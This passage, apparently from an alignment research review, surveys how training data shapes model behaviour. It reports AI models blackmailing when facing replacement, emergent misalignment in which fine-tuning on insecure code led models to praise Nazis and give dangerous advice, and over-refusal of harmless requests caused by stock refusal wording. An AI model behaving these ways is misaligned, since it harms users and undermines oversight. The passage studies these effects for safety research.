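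The rewrite also prevents this experiment from separating the effect of giving reasons from the effect of better responses. An editor using the constitution may add a reason, but may also correct bad advice, notice a risk the draft missed, or return a decision to the people responsible for it. Any of these changes could have lowered the misconduct rate. Kutasov and colleagues describe the step as making the responses "higher quality", and they hypothesize that the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning.

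To isolate the effect of the explanations, researchers could edit each rewritten response again, keeping the advice but replacing the explanations with practical detail of the same length. If models trained on the two versions did equally well, the explanations would not be what mattered. A third version with irrelevant reasons would test whether the content of a reason matters. It might not, because in Si and colleagues' tests of GPT-3, a stock reason attached to each example was enough to steer the model.

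### Stories about other AIs

The same researchers trained models on text with no demonstrations, combining documents about Anthropic's constitution with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. A large enough set of this text cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the only chats used in later training were generic. The constitution doesn't directly mention blackmail scenarios, and the stories weren't about blackmail. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated the character's thoughts to show why the character acted as it did.

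The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behavior. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a less encouraging result for a model similar to its o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy of a pretrained model on 230,000 documents about AIs that act well and another on as many about AIs that act badly, and gave a third copy no documents. All three then got the company's usual reasoning training on mathematics, coding and question answering, but no safety training.

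The documents affected behavior most in tests that resembled them. On multiple-choice questions about fictional AIs, the copy with good stories scored highest and the copy with bad stories scored lowest, as expected. On seven chat tests, the two copies with stories scored about the same, except that good stories led to less blackmail and bad stories led to better behavior on questions that called for concern about people's long-term welfare. Both did at least as well as the copy without stories on every chat test. When the models worked as agents, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

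OpenAI suggests that stories about good or bad AI behavior may simply make the subject more prominent to the model, which would explain why the stories about bad behavior didn't hurt.

The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining*, in which Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) had reported much larger effects. They wrote 2,671 questions that each offer an AI a good and a bad option. For each question, language models wrote thousands of articles, lectures, plot summaries and other texts in which an AI faces a similar choice. Adding the texts in which the AI chooses well to a small model's training data from the start reduced its share of bad choices from 45% to 9%. On textbook questions for which the researchers had generated no documents, the share fell from 40% to 6%. But those questions also had two options and concerned an AI in a dilemma, so they were fairly close to the training data.

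These documents differ from a specification in ways that could explain the weaker result.

| | OpenAI's test | *Model Spec Midtraining* |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the documents | Fictional AIs facing a choice | The policy for the model itself |
| Reasons given | Why this AI avoided the other option | Why each rule exists |
| Amount of text | About 340 million tokens | About 41 million tokens |
| Training that followed | Mathematics, coding, questions | Demonstrations of the policy |

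The stories contain reasons, but each reason belongs to one character in one situation. A reader has to infer the general policy the characters share and then assume that it also applies to the reader. A specification states the policy and identifies the model it applies to. OpenAI lists documents about a model's own specification among the approaches it hasn't tried.

The last row may matter just as much, because documents alone did far worse than documents with demonstrations in Li and colleagues' agent test, and OpenAI's copies had no demonstrations of good conduct. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so its test provides little evidence about using documents to prepare a model for demonstrations.

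Specifications, too, may work less well before some types of training. Baines and colleagues found that charter documents raised one model's rate of following the charter by 34 points when followed by fine-tuning on finished assignments, but by only 8 when followed by reinforcement learning. A version of the model that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

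### A test on Gemini 3 Flash

Researchers at Google DeepMind adapted the methods of both Anthropic teams to a commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash. They began with a short list of desirable traits. Some of the training data was forum threads, emails and research papers describing a Gemini with these traits. The rest was chats in which the assistant showed the traits while giving difficult advice.

The tests put the models in four kinds of situation unlike the chats. In one, the model acted as therapist to a client with delusions, played by another model that tried to get the therapist to confirm the delusions. In another, the model was the email agent facing replacement. The chats improved results on all four tests, sometimes only mildly. The documents improved results on most of them and often added to the effect of the chats.

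This supports the general recipe on a stronger model than Qwen or Llama, but it doesn't show whether giving reasons helps, because the team didn't compare traits with and without explanations. They suspect that a bare list of traits works badly because it produces data in which characters force a trait into every conversation. Their most successful document also explained how to balance the traits and when not to follow them, but they changed other things at the same time.

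In one early failure, they wrote examples in which the assistant asked for clarification of vague requests. Each example was sensible, but the trained model then asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?". As in the marketplace case, the examples showed only one side of the boundary. Every request in them needed a clarifying question, so the model had no examples of when not to ask.

Other early models could list the traits when asked for important values but didn't show them in conversation. The documents taught this recall much better than the chats did. As in the previous section, a model's ability to state a policy was a poor sign that it would act on it.

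The Gemini team also found that the stage where a model criticizes and rewrites each example seemed the most important to get right, and they advise anyone on a tight budget to save the best model for it. This agrees with the result of Kutasov and colleagues' rewriting step, though the Gemini team didn't test the stage separately.

### Rules that no demonstration covers

The main hope for explanations is that a model will apply them to cases its demonstrations don't cover, since nobody can demonstrate everything. Baines and colleagues' trading charter allowed a direct test of this. Seven of its clauses could decide an assignment. The documents covered all seven, but the demonstrations depended on only five. This time, the demonstrations always followed the charter, even when that cost more.

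The models followed those five clauses perfectly, with or without the documents. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them, while Gemma 3 27B followed it 37% of the time with them and 26% without. The gains shrank further when the researchers replaced the documents' worked cases of these two clauses with descriptions. Some of the documents' effect therefore came from the examples in them.

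These documents explained what the charter required but gave little reason for one clause rather than another. A model couldn't infer from the rule putting the crew with the fewest voyages first that a tie goes to the crew that has waited longest. A clause that follows from the same value as the others might be easier to extend, as the cheese experiment suggests. But many real policies also contain rules that don't follow from any value, such as a deadline or a spending limit, and a model probably needs a demonstration of those or the rule itself in the prompt.

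## Narrow training examples with broad effects

Training a model on decisions about one topic can change its behavior on other topics, which developers usually don't expect. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code. The model then gave hostile and harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

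In one training example, which Wen and colleagues reprint, the assistant writes a function that copies a file and then lets every user of the computer change the copy. The assistant gives no warning, and nothing in the data concerns values. Yet a model trained on this data praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

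How often this happened depended on the questions. A second model graded each answer for alignment and coherence, and only coherent answers could count as misaligned. The team found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the team picked the eight afterwards because they showed interesting behavior, but had fixed the 48 in advance. The 6% is therefore the better estimate.

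Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets.

| Training set | The user asks for | The assistant writes | Misaligned on ordinary questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Working code | Insecure code, with no warning | Yes |
| Secure | Working code | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | No |

The third set matters most because its answers are identical to those in the first. Betley and colleagues suggested that the user's request makes the difference. An assistant that slips a flaw into someone's program might just write bad code, or it might be the kind of assistant that harms people. If the user asked for the flaw for a class, the examples no longer suggest malice. Like the documents about cheese preferences, the request explains the behavior and so affects what else the model learns.

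### What a legitimate reason changes

The legitimate reason limits where the misalignment appears but doesn't remove it completely. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the educational set still write insecure code about as often as those trained on the insecure set, and also give some misaligned answers when the prompt begins "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity".

Dubiński and colleagues measured this more closely on GPT-4.1. After training on the educational set, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers wrapped the same questions in a note about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the note. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

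Mixing harmful examples with harmless ones had a similar result. In one experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. After training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. In another experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chats. GPT-4o's misalignment rate on the usual questions stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when told to format its answers as Python strings, a model trained with only 20% insecure code had a misalignment rate of 22.3%.

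A behavior tied to one instruction in training can also appear under an instruction with the opposite meaning. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 innocuous answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Each example came with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the trained models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler without an instruction, but nearly always did with the original one. They often did so even when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The words the two instructions shared seem to have mattered more than what the instructions required.

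### Character, context or similarity

One explanation is that training changes the character the model portrays, often called its persona. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for such a character inside Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. The model processed the same answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while reading) came from the description of the speaker. These differences had much in common across four unrelated topics, including code.

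Removing this shared pattern from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the pattern to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. These results are good evidence that the pattern matters, but removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data, so the test doesn't isolate what caused the misalignment to spread. The original contrast also didn't appear in Nadaf's model, which gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational set.

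*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares training on two kinds of bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. One kind was simply wrong, and the other came from an assistant told to act evil. The evil advice made two models much more misaligned and hardly affected their general knowledge, while the wrong advice lowered their knowledge scores and caused almost no misalignment. Lost ability therefore can't explain the misalignment. But the evil answers are openly malicious, so the models had much less to infer from them than from insecure code.

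A second explanation concerns the context in which training takes place. A chatbot with no special instructions has a default persona, usually a helpful assistant, and developers can ask for others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that the default persona influences all the others, so behavior learned in contexts close to it spreads widely. They trained two small models to show four behaviors, such as mentioning goblins or flattering the user, under 15 different system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation). This made 120 fine-tuned models. They measured how narrowly each behavior spread with

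Δ = B(training prompt) − average of B(other prompts)

where B is how strongly the model shows the behavior. If a model mentions goblins in 90% of answers under the training prompt and in 30% under the others, Δ is 60 points.

The further a training prompt's activations were from the default before fine-tuning, the narrower the behavior tended to be afterwards, with an average correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance directly. They first trained a model to give its default responses under a "playful" prompt, then trained it to flatter users under that prompt. Δ for flattery fell from 26.0 to 5.6.

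This could help explain the result of the educational control, because a user who openly asks for flawed code creates an unusual context, and what the model learns there may not carry over to other contexts. But Zhao and colleagues tested whether a behavior spreads to other system prompts, not whether it spreads from code to questions about human life.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer a third explanation, which doesn't require a character. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they argue that harmful behavior spreads to questions that the original model represents much like the training data. They measured the distance between each test question and the average training question in the original model's activations, then fine-tuned the model and had another model score how evil its answers were. Closer questions tended to get more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of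 −0.73 between distance and score across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation compares groups of up to 20 questions, so predictions for a single question would be less accurate.

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of format by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The advice versions caused more misalignment, and changing the format cut the effect by about half on average. A model trained on harmful advice may misbehave in conversations partly because the training examples look like conversations.

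Li and colleagues say their results rebut the persona explanation, because models told to act evil didn't follow the distance pattern. The correlation averaged only −0.08, but for one of the four models, Olmo-3.1-32B, it was −0.66, about the same as after harmful training. An instruction to be evil also applies to every question, while training might teach a model to be evil only in certain contexts, as Dubiński and colleagues' fish recipes did. The two explanations may therefore be compatible, since a change of character could explain what the model does and similarity could explain in which contexts it does it.

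Training data may also explain why studies disagree about whether misaligned models share an internal direction. Nadaf found a shared direction linked to misalignment in separately trained models, but all of them had trained on harmful advice. Li and colleagues also found similar directions in models trained on advice, but these were not similar to the directions in models trained on insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%.

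Similarity also leaves much unexplained. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before harmful training to predict how harmful its answer to each question would be afterwards. The predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in harmfulness between questions.

### How well the effect holds up

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, comparing a copy of each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models were significantly more misaligned after insecure code in both training runs, and each has more than 200 billion weights. Three others showed the effect in one of the two runs.

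The effect also tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven cases where it occurred, the researchers could stop training before any significant misalignment appeared and keep at least 90% of the coding skill the model was learning. But under prompts designed to provoke bad behavior, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B, one of the two large models, behaved much like the fully trained version.

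Other researchers had reported that a little good training data quickly reverses emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The model recovered after 40 safe examples and stayed well behaved after the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. Because they did reproduce the original misalignment, their result casts doubt on the rapid recovery more than on emergent misalignment itself. They tested mainly one model on one subject.

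A more thorough test needs to separate misalignment from the general damage that fine-tuning can do. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception and discrimination. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. They excluded test questions on the training topic and tracked whether the models became less capable or less coherent. If a model shows a behavior at rate r before training and r′ after, its score is

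(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5, half of the possible increase.

The control models scored close to zero, so the harmful answers caused the spread, not fine-tuning itself or the test prompts. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral lost nearly 7 points on ability tests, which may explain part of its score. Qwen3.8's near-zero score may reflect its unusual design, since the fine-tuning method reached only some of its parts.

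Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and its susceptibility, but their largest model has 70 billion weights and most of their datasets weren't code. Their models averaged zero on Betley and colleagues' eight questions after training on insecure code, which fits Schreiber and Goldstein's results for models of that size, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on their own measure. Two models with the same rate on the eight questions could also differ widely in what they did wrong, most often in deception.

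Wen and colleagues took snapshots of OLMo3 from its initial training and fine-tuned them on insecure code. Some snapshots became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly over a single training run. They suggest that the internal links between insecure code and broader bad behavior may form and break down as training continues. These models were unfinished, and the swings may be smaller in models that have had the usual assistant training.

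Narrow harmful training can change behavior on unrelated subjects, but the rate measured in one model doesn't reliably predict the rate in another. The result also depends on the format of the examples and the length of training. Betley and colleagues' explanation of the educational control has weaker support than the basic effect. Nadaf couldn't reproduce the contrast in one model, and Dubiński and colleagues found that the misalignment could return.

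### Refusals that spread too little

Examples can also teach less than the developer intended. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tried to teach Llama 3 8B to decline factual questions that it would otherwise get wrong. They distinguished two kinds of mistake. The model may name a random city when asked where an obscure person was born, because it knows almost nothing about that person. It may also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because it strongly associates him with that city.

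The researchers trained the model to decline 1,000 questions of the first kind and to keep answering 1,000 questions that it already got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of the first kind and 28% of the second. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had been answering correctly. So it was no more likely to decline questions it got wrong about familiar subjects than questions it could answer.

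The examples fitted two rules, "decline when you would be wrong" and "decline when the subject is unfamiliar", and the model seems to have learned something close to the second. Its internal states when it gives wrong answers about familiar subjects are much like those when it answers correctly. A model trained to decline questions it would get wrong about familiar subjects declined only 33% of new questions of that kind, and 23.5% of those about unfamiliar subjects. More examples might not help if the model has no internal signal that separates its mistakes from its correct answers.

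The wording of refusals in training data can make a model refuse harmless requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models on 256 harmful requests paired with responses that declined them, along with ordinary instructions. They varied whether the response began with a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", or contained only the reason for declining. The table shows the percentage of requests Llama 3.1 8B complied with in two sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon, and two sets of harmful ones.

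| Responses in training | Harmless, set 1 | Harmless, set 2 | Harmful, set 1 | Harmful, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and reason | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| Reason only | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| Reason that names the harmful act | 80 | 72 | 4 | 5 |

The stock refusal seems to have taught the model to react to alarming words. Removing it led the model to answer many more harmless requests, but also a few more harmful ones. A reason that named the act, such as counterfeiting money, worked better than one that referred only to "this kind of behavior". A specific reason probably helps because it shows which part of the request led to the refusal.

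### Predicting the breadth

A developer would like to know how far a behavior will spread before testing every topic. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that one measurement can often predict another. They trained five models of 7 to 14 billion weights to give unsafe or sycophantic (excessively flattering) answers on one topic. They varied settings such as the learning rate and the amount of data, then measured the behavior on that topic and on others. The two rates roughly followed

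Φ⁻¹(rate on new topic) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on training topic)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions will give them to about 31% of home repair questions, and a model that gives them to 84% of medical questions will give them to 50% of home repair questions.

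For a given pair of topics, the models mostly fell on the same line. A line fitted without one model typically explained 94% of the variation in that model's rates for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe answers. There were exceptions, such as OLMo-3-7B, which was trained on unsafe advice about extreme sports and spread the behavior to medical questions much less than the other models did.

This method can predict a new model's behavior only on topics that the developer has already measured in other models. Each pair of topics needs its own line, and the researchers chose the topics in advance. The topics were also all requests for advice, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that harmful behavior spreads easily between requests of that kind.

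Changing the learning rate or stopping training earlier mostly reduced the behavior's spread by making the model learn it less well. Schreiber and Goldstein found that early stopping preserved most of the coding skill without a statistically significant rise in misalignment. The two results may be compatible despite the apparent conflict, because Schreiber and Goldstein measured a different kind of behavior on mostly larger models, and a statistically insignificant rise can still be real.

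Training only the last three layers of the model limited the spread of unsafe answers. For spread from medical questions to home repairs, β was 0.37 when only the last three layers were trained and 0.63 when only the first three were. The choice of layers hardly mattered for sycophancy, which was about as common on new topics as on the training topic.

### Testing a model trained on curated decisions

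None of these experiments trained a model on moderation rulings. Correct rulings seem less likely than harmful answers to produce hostility on other subjects. But when Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers from a chemistry question site, even the highest-rated answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the lowest-rated ones.

Suppose the marketplace fine-tunes a chatbot on thousands of rulings about knives. Testing it only on more knife listings would miss most of the problems described here. The marketplace could add these tests:

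| Test | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Listings for garden shears and woodcarving knives | The model learned a different rule from the one intended |
| Knife listings it should allow, and listings that only sound dangerous | It reacts to words instead of the features that matter |
| The same knives described in a chat | Its decision depends on the listing format |
| Ordinary questions about health, money or other people | Its behavior has changed outside moderation |
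| Those questions laid out like a listing | The change appears only with cues from training |
| Arithmetic and general knowledge | It has lost ability |

Evaluators should run the same tests on the original model and on a copy of it trained on the same listings for a harmless task, such as naming each product's category. If the copy changes as much as the moderation model, the rulings are not the cause.

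The marketplace should also train the model more than once. Schreiber and Goldstein's three inconsistent models would have looked safe or unsafe depending on which run a tester checked. Domingues and colleagues trained each of their models only once per dataset, so their small margins of error don't include variation between training runs.
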